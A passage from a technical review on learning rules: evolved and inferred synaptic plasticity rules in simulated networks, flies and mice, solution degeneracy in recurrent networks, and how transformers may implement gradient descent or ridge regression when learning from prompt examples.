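Which rule counts as simplest also depends on how the researchers write the formula. Their formula has separate terms for the reward and the output, so "input times reward" needs one term and the delta rule needs two. If they had used the prediction error, R − y, in place of the reward, the delta rule would need one term, x(R − y), and "input times reward" would need two, x(R − y) + xy. The same kind of penalty could then favour a different rule for the same agents and task.

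The researchers also suggest that comparing the form of a biological learning rule with those of rules evolved in simulations for known objectives could help to reveal the biological rule's objective. The table shows, however, that the delta rule evolved both in stationary agents scored on predicting values and in moving agents that only had to eat good food. The two groups normalised their weights differently, so someone who found the delta rule in an animal would also need to know how the animal's synapses are normalised before concluding that the rule had evolved to predict values.

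A direct test in the simulation would be to replace an unpenalised agent's learning rule with the delta rule, keep its motor network and try a range of learning rates. If the agent's fitness stayed the same, the delta rule would be a fair summary of what its original rule achieves. If its fitness fell at every learning rate, the original rule must do something that the delta rule doesn't.

### Different solutions in recurrent networks

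Researchers have studied the effect of such constraints on a much larger scale in recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another so that earlier inputs can affect later activity. In most of this work, all the networks learn by the same training method but end up with different mechanisms, so the results apply to learning rules only by analogy.

In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) began with a network of two units and four weights that started in one state and had to be in a target state at a set time. They trained 10,000 such networks from random starting weights. Some came to rest near the target, some circled past it repeatedly, and some passed through it before their activity died away. These differences did not affect the score, which depended only on the state at the set time.

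Turner and colleagues then trained 400 larger networks on each of three harder tasks, and found that the networks for each task fell into a few types. In one task, a network received two pulses and had to produce a third after an equal interval. Some networks went through the same sequence of activity to time both intervals. These worked well for the intervals used in training, but if the second pulse came much later than usual, they could respond before it arrived.

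An earlier study of thousands of networks found that the underlying computation was largely the same in all of them. Turner and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of tasks and to their use of inputs outside the training range.

A task can also fix one part of a mechanism and let the rest vary. In all 20 training runs of Yamaguti and Nakamura's rhythm-switching networks, a distinct population of units produced the slowest rhythm, but the other three rhythms shared units in different ways from run to run.

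### Variety in behaviour, dynamics and weights

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examines what controls this variety in 3,400 networks, each trained on one of four tasks: remembering recent signals, comparing two pulses, generating waves or keeping track of a position. Training continued until all the networks on a task had a similarly low error.

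The researchers measured variety at three levels:

- For behaviour, they made the trials or delays twice as long as in training and measured how much the networks' errors differed.
- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts how each network's activity changes from one step to the next, and compared these rules.
- For weights, they measured the distance between two networks' connections after renumbering the units to match as closely as possible.

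| An increase in | Variety in behaviour | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Feature learning | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Network size | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Regularisation | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Adding channels was one way to make a task more complex. A network that remembers whether the last signal on each channel was up or down needs 8 memory states for three channels and 65,536 for 16. Fewer patterns of activity can solve a harder task, so the networks' dynamics became more alike, but their weights diverged, partly because harder tasks moved them further from their random starting points.

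Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity rather than using the random patterns it started with. When Huang and colleagues increased it directly, the networks' dynamics again became more similar while their weights became more different. But the networks also differed more in their errors on longer trials. The researchers suspect that the networks had fitted the training conditions too closely. Networks with similar dynamics during training may therefore still behave differently under other conditions.

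The researchers held feature learning constant to isolate the effect of size, because in ordinary training wider networks tend to do less feature learning, which can make their dynamics more varied. For regularisation, the researchers used one penalty that drove many weights to zero and another that confined the weights to a few dominant patterns.

The results for weights need some caution because the measure is an absolute distance. Halving every weight in two networks would halve the distance between them, so a penalty that shrinks weights can lower the measure without making the networks more alike in any other respect. When comparing networks of different sizes, the researchers divided the distance by the number of weights. With the starting weights they describe, that figure would fall at least fourfold from 32 to 512 units even for untrained, random networks. The measure of dynamics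 is less vulnerable because rescaling all of a network's activity leaves the fitted rule unchanged.

The behavioural measure compares total errors, so it cannot distinguish two networks that make different mistakes of the same overall size.

In an article on the study *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) advise researchers looking for shared mechanisms to use larger networks, harder tasks or regularisation, and those interested in individual differences to do the opposite. This advice is useful for controlling a model, but as with the penalised foragers, all the networks may share a mechanism either because the task requires it or because the penalty favours it.

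Another kind of bottleneck restricts how a network's weights are specified. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) used a second network to generate the weights of a recurrent one, much as a genome specifies a brain without listing every synapse. The generated networks performed as well as directly trained ones, and their weights were far more compressed. Even with this compression, separate runs may arrive at different solutions.

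### Simplicity, efficiency and robustness

Training can narrow the range of solutions even without an added penalty. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 networks on each of three tasks, varying the size and random values of the starting weights. On each task, all 40 learned essentially the same solution. The networks typically stored information in stable patterns of activity that lasted until the information was used.

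The researchers then looked for other solutions by training a new network on the same task, with a penalty if its activity could be used to predict the activity of the first. The penalty ignored the part of the activity that drives the output, since two successful networks must share that part. The new networks solved the tasks with oscillating activity, although sometimes less accurately.

The standard networks usually did better under the training conditions. But one alternative network did better on a memory task when noise and memory load were both high, and another did better at adding up very noisy signals. So separate training runs may agree because the training method favours one solution, even though others would work.

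In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) examined which solutions different kinds of efficiency favour. Their simplest network received a number and only had to reproduce it after a delay.

Keeping the weights small favoured a single pattern of activity that held the number throughout the delay, which resembles what standard training produces. Keeping the activity low instead favoured a solution similar to a chain of units that amplifies a faint signal so that it peaks when the output is due. This solution requires large weights and makes the network sensitive to noise.

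Low activity and resistance to noise conflict. Suppose the stored number is 1. Let a be the vector of the units' activities at one moment during the delay, and let q be the vector of how strongly each unit's activity at that moment affects the final output. Since the network is linear, the final output is a·q, which has to equal 1, so the lengths of a and q must multiply to at least 1. If a has a length of 0.1, q must have a length of at least 10, and a disturbance in the most sensitive direction grows at least tenfold by the time it reaches the output.

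Nonlinear networks showed a similar conflict. "Efficient" could mean small weights or low activity, and the two lead to different mechanisms for the same task. The choice of penalty therefore matters as much as its strength.

Qian and Pehlevan also compared such networks with recordings from the motor cortex of mice that had to remember a cue before responding. They trained the networks to reproduce one summary of the recorded activity up to the start of the response, then tested how well they predicted the rest. Networks at either extreme predicted poorly. The signal faded too soon in networks with very low activity and did not fade at all in those with very small weights. Networks that balanced the two did better, but they could hold their choice through an unusually long delay, as the mice did, only if they were trained with noise.

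## Learning rules in models of the brain, and whether data can tell them apart

Neuroscientists can record many neurons at once, but they cannot yet follow many synapses in a living brain while an animal learns, so they study plasticity rules indirectly. Some search by computer for rules that would give a simulated network the abilities of a real one, while others infer the rule from recordings or an animal's choices. The searches give an idea of how many rules could produce an ability, and the inference studies show how much that number can fall with better data.

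### Rules that keep a network stable

Most of these searches use spiking networks, whose simulated neurons communicate by brief pulses, as real neurons do. A neuron is excitatory if it makes the cells it connects to more likely to fire, and inhibitory if it makes them less likely to fire. *Evolving to learn* (Jordan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) evolved short formulas for plasticity in such networks and found several that differed in form but did the same job.

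Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules*, looked for rules that would keep a network firing at about 10 spikes per second. In their simplest formula, a synapse changes only when one of its two cells fires:

- Each presynaptic spike changes the weight by α + κ × (recent postsynaptic activity).
- Each postsynaptic spike changes the weight by β + γ × (recent presynaptic activity).

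Recent activity is a trace that jumps with each spike and then decays. The two decay times complete the rule's six parameters.

A short calculation shows why many settings of these parameters work. Suppose each spike adds 1 to a trace, both traces decay with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, and the two cells fire independently at rates of r_pre and r_post spikes per second. The traces then average 0.02r_pre and 0.02r_post, and the average change in the weight per second is

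αr_pre + βr_post + 0.02(γ + κ)r_pre r_post

Only the sum of γ and κ matters here. For a synapse from an inhibitory to an excitatory cell, with α = −0.2 and β = 0, the weight changes by an average of 0.02r_post − 0.2 per presynaptic spike, whether γ is 1 and κ is 0 or the other way round. The average change is zero when the excitatory cell fires at 10 spikes per second. If the cell fires at 12, the inhibition strengthens by 0.04 per presynaptic spike, which slows the cell down.

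But the two versions respond in opposite ways to the order of spikes. If the presynaptic cell fires once and the postsynaptic cell fires 10 milliseconds later, the weight rises by 0.41 with γ = 1 but falls by 0.2 with κ = 1. Reversing the order swaps these results. Physiologists can test this on single synapses by triggering pairs of spikes at set delays, but they could not distinguish the two rules from average firing rates.

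The formula also accounts for Confavreux and colleagues' finding that, in their searches, a higher α usually went with a lower β. When both cells fire at the same rate, raising α and lowering β by the same amount doesn't alter the average change.

The researchers then searched for rules that produced familiarity detection, meaning that the network responded more strongly to a stimulus it had been shown many times than to a new one. Plasticity in either the synapses between excitatory cells or those from inhibitory to excitatory cells was enough by itself. Someone who recorded only the stronger response would not know which synapses had changed, let alone by what rule.

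This method finds one rule per run. In *Memory by a thousand rules*, Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues (2025) used automated searches to collect thousands. Each candidate was a set of four rules, one for each kind of connection among excitatory and inhibitory cells. The researchers selected these sets only for keeping the network stable, yet simple forms of memory such as novelty detection were almost unavoidable. Most of the rules were unstable in isolation, so studying one kind of synapse alone could mislead researchers about what its rule does in a working network.

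*Memory by accident* explains why stability brings memory with it. Many different sets of weights keep a network stable, and the set it settles on depends on the inputs it has received. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, each carrying a different stimulus, and both weights start at 2. A rule pushes the neuron's output towards 1 by changing the weights of whichever inputs are active:

Δwᵢ = ηxᵢ(1 − y)

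After many presentations of one stimulus, its weight has fallen to 1, while the other stimulus's weight is still 2. The neuron now responds twice as strongly to the new stimulus, so it detects novelty even though the rule only regulates its firing.

Nearly every stabilising rule in these searches produces a novelty response, so the response is weak evidence about the rule behind it. How long the memory lasts is more informative. In *Memory as a byproduct of stability through hysteresis* (Confavreux, 2025), memory traces lasted from seconds to hours depending on the rule. In simpler networks that can be analysed mathematically, a rule that stabilised activity with the smallest total change in the weights would leave no such trace.

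Requiring more complex abilities also narrows the choice of rules. Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues had to search further for rules that produced replay, in which a network later repeats an earlier pattern of activity, or a response to familiar stimuli in an unfamiliar context. But comparison with real recordings still left many candidates. The earlier *Memories by a thousand rules* (Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) compared its networks with published recordings of responses to familiar and new stimuli, and found whole regions of the space of rules that reproduced features of the data.

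### Presynaptic rules in a model of the visual cortex

In *Discovering Heterogeneous Synaptic Plasticity Rules via Large-Scale Neural Evolution*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a more realistic network a more specific task. Their model of the mouse's primary visual cortex had 3,000 spiking neurons of 17 types, with connections and starting weights based on measurements. The network received a series of images and had to signal whether each differed from the one before. It signalled a change when the average firing rate of a group of excitatory cells exceeded a threshold, which evolved along with the rule.

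A rule could combine up to 25 terms, built from spikes, traces of recent activity and a reward prediction error. Separate coefficients for different types of neuron and synapse gave each rule 2,645 adjustable numbers. To test each rule, the researchers ran the network for 100 trials with plasticity on, then measured its accuracy over 100 trials with plasticity off. They evolved a population of 4,000 rules for 150 generations, selecting for accuracy, few terms and four measures of realistic firing. They kept 70 of the final rules.

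Of these 70 rules, 34 had a single term, which depended only on presynaptic spikes. Under such a rule, each time a neuron fires, its outgoing synapses change by an amount that depends on the neuron's type, regardless of reward or the receiving cell's activity. These rules averaged 65.2% accuracy across a task with striped patterns (gratings) and one with natural images, and the best of them reached 70.3%. The best rule overall had five terms, one involving reward, and reached 71.9%. Ye and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that mice score about 60% on gratings and 73% on natural images.

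The task was less demanding than it sounds, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem that very different rules can all account for a mouse's performance. Chance is 50%, and the best of 3,000 random, unevolved rules scored 68.5%, more than the average presynaptic rule. A typical random rule scored 50%, and at some point all the neurons in its network fired at once. Much of what evolution had to do may have been to avoid runaway activity.

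A presynaptic rule also receives no information about whether the network's answers were right. It cannot discover what the task is during the 100 trials, so evolution must have built that knowledge into the coefficients and the threshold. Ye and colleagues likewise interpret the result as a possible model of innate abilities. They report that training the network by gradient descent took nearly 5,000 times as many trials to reach a similar accuracy on gratings, but evolution had carried out roughly 600,000 tests of rules by the end of the search. A control that kept the original weights and evolved only the threshold would show how much the plasticity contributes.

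The comparison with mice is loose as well. The 60% figure is for gratings that differed by 5 degrees. The model's gratings came from a range of 60 degrees, so they would differ by 20 degrees on average if the program drew each one independently. Ye and colleagues considered it biologically ideal for maximum firing rates to be below 30 spikes per second, but the presynaptic rules averaged 157, and none of the formulas they kept had a rate below 115.

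The large share of presynaptic rules does not suggest that brains use them either, because the search favoured rules with few terms. This gave one-term rules an advantage unrelated to accuracy, like the one simple rules had among the penalised foragers.

Longer training separated rules that had scored about the same. The best five-term rule kept its accuracy over far more trials than it had evolved for, while most of the others deteriorated, especially those without reward. A purely presynaptic rule inevitably deteriorates, because every spike from a given type of neuron pushes the weight in the same direction. The weight stops moving only when it reaches a limit set by the researchers.

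### Damaging the synapses

Learning rules can also behave differently when the network is damaged. In HVC, a brain area in zebra finches, neurons fire in a fixed sequence that times the bird's song. In *Discovering plasticity rules that organize and maintain neural circuits*, Bell, Duffy and Fairhall (2024) evolved rules that organised small random networks to fire in similar sequences. They scored each rule mainly by how accurately the time since the sequence began could be estimated from a network's activity.

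They then compared the evolved rules with an older rule that keeps order by capping the strength of synapses. In undisturbed networks, the differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers next let synapses disappear at random and new, weak ones form, at a rate that gave each synapse a 90% chance of surviving the test. With this turnover, the evolved rules did clearly better (p = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ and p = 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ in the two comparisons).

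The evolved rules probably had an advantage even without damage, though. Their advantage was about 0.3 standard deviations in undisturbed networks, and damage increased it to about 0.45.

Damage during evolution also changed which rule emerged. The rule that evolved with damage had one term that steadily strengthened every synapse, which would help new synapses grow, and another that limited the neuron's activity. Bell and colleagues describe the rule that evolved without damage as a version of Oja's rule, a classic in the field, that takes the order of firing into account.

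### Inferring Oja's rule from a neuron's output

Oja's rule, which Erkki Oja published in 1982, is a Hebbian rule with a built-in brake:

Δwᵢ = η(xᵢy − y²wᵢ)

where y = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N. The first term is the simple Hebbian rule, and the second shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. For small steps, their combined effect on the sum of the squared weights, L, is

change in L = 2ηy²(1 − L)

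L therefore rises when it is below 1 and falls when it is above 1, so the weights cannot grow without limit.

The rule also turns the weights towards the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. Suppose a neuron has two independent inputs that average zero, with variances of 4 and 1. On average, the Hebbian term changes the weights by 4w₁ and w₂, each multiplied by the learning rate, so the first weight grows faster relative to its size. The weights end up at 1 and 0, or −1 and 0 if the first one started out negative.

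In *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules*, Ramesh and colleagues simulated a neuron of this kind with three inputs and recorded its output over 200 time steps, for 100 different inputs and random starting weights. They then tried to recover the rule from these recordings, using a small neural network instead of a formula. This network could represent almost any rule based on a synapse's input, output and weight.

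They trained this flexible rule with a generative adversarial network, which sets two networks against each other. One network used the flexible rule to generate artificial recordings. The other learned to distinguish these from recordings made with Oja's rule, and the flexible rule was adjusted until the artificial recordings were hard to detect. The method therefore matched the overall statistics of the output rather than each individual recording.

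The fitted rule reproduced these statistics even on recordings that were not used to fit it. But its weights did not approach the first principal component, and it strengthened and weakened synapses under different conditions than Oja's rule did. Giving the rule access to more of the network's activity and weights produced further rules, each different from the last. Even a version that started close to Oja's rule ended up with different weights. Ramesh and colleagues concluded that researchers should study whole families of rules and look for predictions that all their members share.

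### What the reviewers disputed

The third reviewer shared the second's suspicion that the result came from ignoring the neuron's inputs. The two-input neuron above shows how ignoring inputs can hide a difference in weights. Suppose its inputs follow bell curves. With weights of either 1 and 0 or 0 and 2, the output follows the same curve, with a variance of 4. Outputs alone could not distinguish the two neurons, however many were recorded, although one transmits only the first input and the other only the second. If the inputs are also known, a single observation is enough. When both inputs are 1, one neuron's output is 1 and the other's is 2.

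The third reviewer pointed out that the fitted rules are not functionally equivalent to Oja's rule, in that the neuron no longer extracts the first principal component. A downstream network that needed that component would do badly with them. The reviewer added that experimenters know the circuits they record receive inputs, and often measure those inputs. A method that used the relationship between inputs and outputs might have found the right rule.

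The first reviewer also called the fits reasonable but imperfect, and the second found them unimpressive. Some of the differences between the rules could therefore be fitting errors. If a better fit would have ruled out a candidate rule, that rule does not belong to the equivalence class.

The second reviewer's argument about polynomials also applies when researchers record activity instead of weights. In a linear neuron, the next output is also a polynomial function of the current inputs, weights and output, and of the next inputs.

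This argument requires the input, weight and output in the rule to vary independently, a condition the reviewer did not state. In a neuron with a single input they cannot, because y is always wx. The terms y² and xyw are then equal, so no experiment on that neuron could distinguish a rule containing one from a rule containing the other. With three inputs, this problem disappears because a synapse's own input and weight can stay fixed while the other two inputs change the output. An experimenter could also measure each weight by setting its input to 1 and the others to 0. The output then equals that weight, provided learning is slow enough for the weights to stay nearly constant during the test.

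*eLife* lists the preprint as not revised, and the published reviews include no reply from Ramesh and colleagues. In the paper, they concede that finding several workable rules in theory does not prove that brains use them. They also say that researchers might be able to infer more complex rules in larger networks without ambiguity, but think that this complexity would probably make degeneracy more likely.

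Several of them later worked on the searches for thousands of rules. Those results support the idea that many rules can serve the same function, but they do not answer the reviewers' point about what richer recordings could reveal.

### Recovering the rule from inputs and outputs

Mehta and colleagues recovered Oja's rule from simulated activity. They wrote the learning rule as a sum of 27 terms, each a product of the input x, output y and weight w raised to powers from 0 to 2. In this formula, Oja's rule has a coefficient of 1 for xy, −1 for y²w and 0 for the other 25 terms. Their program gave a model network the same inputs as the original and adjusted the coefficients to reduce the difference between the model's activity and the recorded activity at each moment. The two coefficients approached 1 and −1, and the rest approached zero. The model's weights also came to match the true ones,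 although the program had fitted only the activity.

Their approach differed from that of Ramesh and colleagues in at least three ways: it used the inputs, matched individual recordings and allowed a much narrower range of rules. Comparing the two studies cannot show which difference mattered most. Fitting the flexible rule to data that included the inputs would help to separate their effects. If the fit still produced the wrong rule, the cause would be the flexibility or the training method.

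Mehta and colleagues also tested the method on imperfect recordings. It still worked well with activity from only half of the neurons, but noise made it less accurate. When recordings were both sparse and noisy, it could no longer find the few correct terms. They acknowledge that the method may fail to find a unique, simple rule even with extensive data.

The simulation also assumed that the researchers knew exactly how the neurons were connected. Maps of the connections in small brains are making this assumption more realistic, but an error in a map could lead researchers to infer the wrong rule.

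### Inferring rules from choices

Choices are easier to record than neural activity, but they carry less information. To test how much they reveal, Mehta and colleagues simulated an animal that accepts or rejects a series of stimuli and learns from the rewards. They fitted a model to only the stimuli, choices and rewards, and repeated the test with several learning rules. In the table, r is the reward minus its recent average. The second column shows how well the fitted model explained the choices, and the third shows how closely its weights followed the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

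| Rule that generated the choices | Choices explained | Match to the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| xr² − 0.05y | 34% | 0.96 |
| xr − 0.05w | 52% | 0.70 |
| xr | 62% | 0.78 |
| xywr − 0.05r | 84% | 0.41 |

The model that explained the choices best had the least accurate weights, and the model that explained them worst had the most accurate weights. One likely reason is that some rules lead to more decisive behaviour than others. If an animal almost always accepts a stimulus, a model can predict its choices well even with the wrong rule, but if the animal accepts the stimulus 60% of the time, even the true rule will predict individual choices poorly.

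Collecting more choices did not solve the problem either. When the researchers increased the number of trials from 240 to 1,920, the share of behaviour explained rose from 62% to 80%, but the match to the true weights fell from 0.78 to 0.64. They suspect that the program overfitted, meaning it adapted to accidental features of the long series of choices.

Mehta and colleagues then applied the method to 18 fruit flies that chose repeatedly between two odours with different chances of a reward. Adding a term that let each weight decay improved the fit (p = 5 × 10⁻⁵), which suggests that the flies actively forget. There was weaker evidence that the flies also compare each reward with the reward they expect. A rule that included the expected reward fitted most flies better, but the p-value was 0.067.

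The two mechanisms are hard to distinguish because decay can imitate expectation. Consider the rules

Δw = ηx(R − R̄)

Δw = ηxR − kw

where R̄ is the average reward. If the odour is always present, so that x is 1, the weight under the decay rule settles near ηR̄/k, where gains and losses balance. At that value kw equals ηR̄, so the change is η(R − R̄), exactly as in the rule with an expected reward.

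A period without the odour would distinguish the two rules. With x at 0, the expectation rule leaves the weight unchanged, while the decay rule keeps reducing it. If k is 0.01, 37% of the weight would remain after 100 trials. A fly with the decay rule would then have a weaker preference for the odour when it was presented again. If flies use both mechanisms, researchers could use the same test to measure the decay before looking for an effect of expectation.

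### Learning rules in mice

Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, studied mice learning from scratch to turn a wheel to report whether a pattern was on the left or right of a screen. They described each mouse's behaviour at any moment by two weights, one for its sensitivity to the pattern and one for its bias towards a side. They then trained a neural network to predict changes in these weights, using the stimulus, the choice, the reward and the weights themselves as inputs.

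The method worked in simulations with REINFORCE, a standard rule that makes a rewarded choice more likely in future, especially if it was unlikely before. The inferred rule became more accurate with more data. In another simulation, learning also depended on earlier trials. The basic method missed this because a method can only infer rules it can represent, and this one had no way to represent earlier trials. A version with a memory detected this dependence.

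The researchers fitted both versions to one group of mice and used them to predict the choices of other mice. They scored each model by its log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when the model gives higher probabilities to the choices those mice made.

| Model | Log-likelihood for new mice |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −60,576 |
| Flexible rule without memory | −60,360 |
| Flexible rule with memory | −59,892 |

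The last model improves on the first by only about 1%, but memory helped consistently across mice (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁸). Under the inferred rules, the weights tended to change after an error in a way that made the mouse less accurate, and learning was faster after a run of rewarded trials.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that choices do not determine the rule uniquely. When they refitted the models from different random starting points, the models predicted behaviour about equally well, but their rules varied somewhat. The main features appeared every time, so they are more credible than the exact shape of any one fitted rule. Forbidding the harmful changes after errors also made the predictions much worse.

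However, repeated fits cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. Pooling the mice, which the researchers did to get enough data, may have caused such a mistake. In a simulation that mixed individuals with different rules, the method recovered an intermediate rule. Differences between mice might also be mistaken for an effect of past rewards. A pooled model will underestimate the weights of a mouse that learns faster than average, and a run of correct choices is a sign of this. A model with memory could raise its estimate after such a run, which would look like faster learning after rewards even if no mouse's rule depended on earlier trials. Simulating mice that differ only in their learning rates would show how large this effect could be.

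The harmful changes after errors also have several possible explanations. Liu and colleagues mention forgetting, a tendency to repeat the last choice, and an error in the model. The size of the weight may help distinguish the first two. Simple forgetting would shrink a weight in proportion to its size, so it would not change a weight of zero, whereas a tendency to repeat mistaken choices could still push that weight in the wrong direction.

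Finally, the method assumes a particular way of turning weights into choices. Its performance dropped significantly when the simulated animals instead combined information by multiplication. Part of an inferred learning rule may therefore reflect a mistaken assumption about how weights become choices.

### Choosing what to measure

The simulated experiments in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* help show which neural measurements are worth making. They compared two forms of backpropagation (gradient descent with momentum, and Adam), feedback alignment, and information alignment, which trains the feedback connections instead of leaving them random. The best classifier made few mistakes in identifying the rule, and it mostly confused the two forms of backpropagation, which follow the same error signal but take steps of different sizes.

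Final performance was a poor guide to which learning rule a network had used. Information alignment and gradient descent with momentum reached similar accuracy on a large image-recognition test, but measurements taken during training separated them easily. The paper also cites earlier work in which average responses recorded from adult monkeys passively viewing images could not distinguish many kinds of rule. When access to the training process was limited, measurements spread widely across training were more useful than ones taken close together.

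The classifier also worked on types of network it had not trained on. It did less well when the task changed, especially from learning with labelled examples to learning without them. This would be a serious problem in a brain, where researchers may not know what objective a circuit serves. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) finds that the architecture and the learning rule both affect which averages of neural activity are informative. Researchers may therefore need some idea of the candidate architectures and learning rules before they can decide what to record.

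Experimenters can also control the readout. In a brain–machine interface, a computer turns the activity of recorded neurons into the movement of a cursor or other device. The experimenters choose this mapping, so they know how each recorded neuron affects the movement and which changes in activity would reduce the error.

Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022) proposed using such interfaces to distinguish supervised learning, which relies on a detailed error signal, from reinforcement learning, which relies on a measure of success. Mehta and colleagues describe the proposed measure as using changes in how activity flows through a recurrent network. The first reviewer of Ramesh and colleagues' study cited the work by Portes and colleagues as a model for more informative experiments.

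The table collects these measurements, most of which come from simulations in which the researchers knew the true rule. For the flies and mice, there is no independent measurement of the synapses to check the inferred rules against.

| Measurement | What it can separate | What it may leave unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Average firing rates | Rules that stabilise a network from rules that don't | Rules with opposite responses to the order of spikes |
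| Pairs of spikes at set delays | Rules that respond differently to spike timing | The effects of reward and of plasticity at other synapses |
| Output of a neuron without its inputs | Rules that give outputs with different statistics | Rules that learn different things from the same inputs |
| Inputs and outputs throughout learning | Oja's rule from other rules in a limited family | Terms that are equal for every input tested |
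| Activity statistics throughout learning | Broad classes, such as backpropagation and feedback alignment | Exact coefficients |
| Choices | Rules with and without forgetting, if the task includes suitable breaks | Rules that give the same probabilities of each choice |
| Longer training or loss of synapses | Rules that maintain a network from rules that only set it up | Rules that recover equally well |
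| Brain–machine interface | Supervised from reinforcement learning, according to the proposal | Different rules of the same type |

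## Learning rules that AI systems acquire in training

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network and record the activity of every unit, so they avoid most of the measurement problems that neuroscientists face. But if a network acquired its learning rule in training, they still have to work out what the rule is. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, although nobody programmed a procedure for this. Researchers have also used automated search to find a rule for training game-playing agents, and that rule is a neural network instead of a formula.

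### Learning from a prompt

A transformer represents each piece of its input as a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention mechanism, which lets one position draw on information from others. The network's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, but its answers often improve if the prompt contains solved examples of the task. Researchers call this in-context learning.

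Because the weights are fixed, the network must store anything it learns from the examples in its internal activity. The learning rule is how the layers update that activity, and the outer search is the training that set the weights.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced a simple test that later studies adopted. For each prompt, a program draws a hidden list of 20 weights, w, and a series of random inputs, each a list of 20 numbers. The output for an input x is the weighted sum w·x. The prompt gives several inputs with their outputs and ends with a new input whose output the transformer has to predict. The weights are different in every prompt, so the transformer has to infer them from the examples. The foragers faced the same kind of problem, with ingredient values as the hidden weights.

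The advantage of this test is that statisticians know the best solution, least squares, and several ways to compute it.

### Three candidate procedures

Let X be the table of example inputs, with one row per example, and let y be the list of their outputs. Let S be XᵀX, a matrix that describes how the inputs vary.

Gradient descent applies the delta rule to all the examples at once and repeats this as often as needed:

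w_new = w + ηXᵀ(y − Xw)

Ridge regression calculates the weights directly:

w = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the method pulls the weights towards zero. When λ is zero, the method is least squares.

A Newton-type method improves an estimate, M, of the inverse of S, and then uses it to calculate the weights:

M_new = 2M − MSM, w = MXᵀy

Suppose two hidden weights both equal 1, and the network has to predict the output for the input (1, 1). The correct output is 2. Prompt A gives the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 3), both with an output of 3. Prompt B gives (1, 0) with an output of 1 and (0, 3) with an output of 3. In the table, η is 0.1, λ is 1, gradient descent starts with weights of zero, and M starts at 0.1 times the identity matrix.

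| Procedure | Prediction from prompt A | Prediction from prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 1 step | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Ridge regression | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| Gradient descent, 8 steps | 2.00 | 1.57 |
| Newton-type method, 3 iterations | 2.00 | 1.57 |
| Least squares | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With prompt A, ridge regression and one step of gradient descent both estimate each weight as 0.9. With prompt B, gradient descent gives 0.1 and 0.9, while ridge regression gives 0.5 and 0.9. Even then, the two methods make the same prediction for the input (0, 1), which doesn't involve the first weight. Comparing predictions can therefore miss a difference between methods if the prompts or the final inputs don't vary enough.

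Eight steps of gradient descent match three Newton iterations in both prompts. With prompt B, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in the first weight by 0.9, while each Newton iteration squares the fraction of the error that remains. After eight steps or three iterations, 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the error is left. With these starting points, k Newton iterations always give the same weights as 2ᵏ steps of gradient descent. No set of final predictions could therefore distinguish the two methods, but the number of layers a network needs might distinguish them.

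### Evidence for gradient descent

A single attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. Starting from zero, one step gives the weights ηXᵀy, so the prediction for a new input q is

η[y₁(x₁·q) + y₂(x₂·q) + …]

An attention layer can compute this sum by comparing q with each example input and adding up the example outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches q. Standard attention also applies softmax, which converts the comparisons into positive numbers that add up to 1. Linear attention omits this step, so the correspondence is exact.

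In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) tested whether training leads to this solution. They trained one layer of linear attention on prompts with ten examples, and its predictions almost perfectly matched those of one step of gradient descent. The trained weights also matched the ones they had derived by hand, after they corrected for scale. They needed this correction because only certain products of the weight matrices affect the output, as in the circuit where weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as weights of 1 and 6.

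Their other tests compared the procedures more directly. Averaging the trained weights with the hand-derived ones did not change the error. When the researchers drew inputs from a wider or narrower range than in training, the layer's error changed just as gradient descent's did. They also applied the layer repeatedly, although they had trained it to act only once, and the error fell as it would with further steps of gradient descent. Together, these results make a strong case that this very small network performs gradient descent.

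Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also multiplies the inputs by I − γS between steps. With γ at 1/18, the inputs in prompt B change from (1, 0) and (0, 3) to about (0.94, 0) and (0, 1.5). The inputs are now closer in length, so the next step can make good progress in both directions.

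The evidence for GD++ is weaker in the deeper networks. For GD++ to match a network with five different layers, the researchers had to tune two settings for each layer. Averaging the network's weights with the hand-derived ones also no longer preserved its performance.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, investigated the same hypothesis at about the same time. They proved that transformers could implement both gradient descent and ridge regression, and then trained networks with standard attention on problems with eight hidden weights. Which method best matched the predictions depended on the number of layers:

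- With one layer, it was a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor.
- With two to four layers, it was ridge regression.
- With eight or more, it was least squares.

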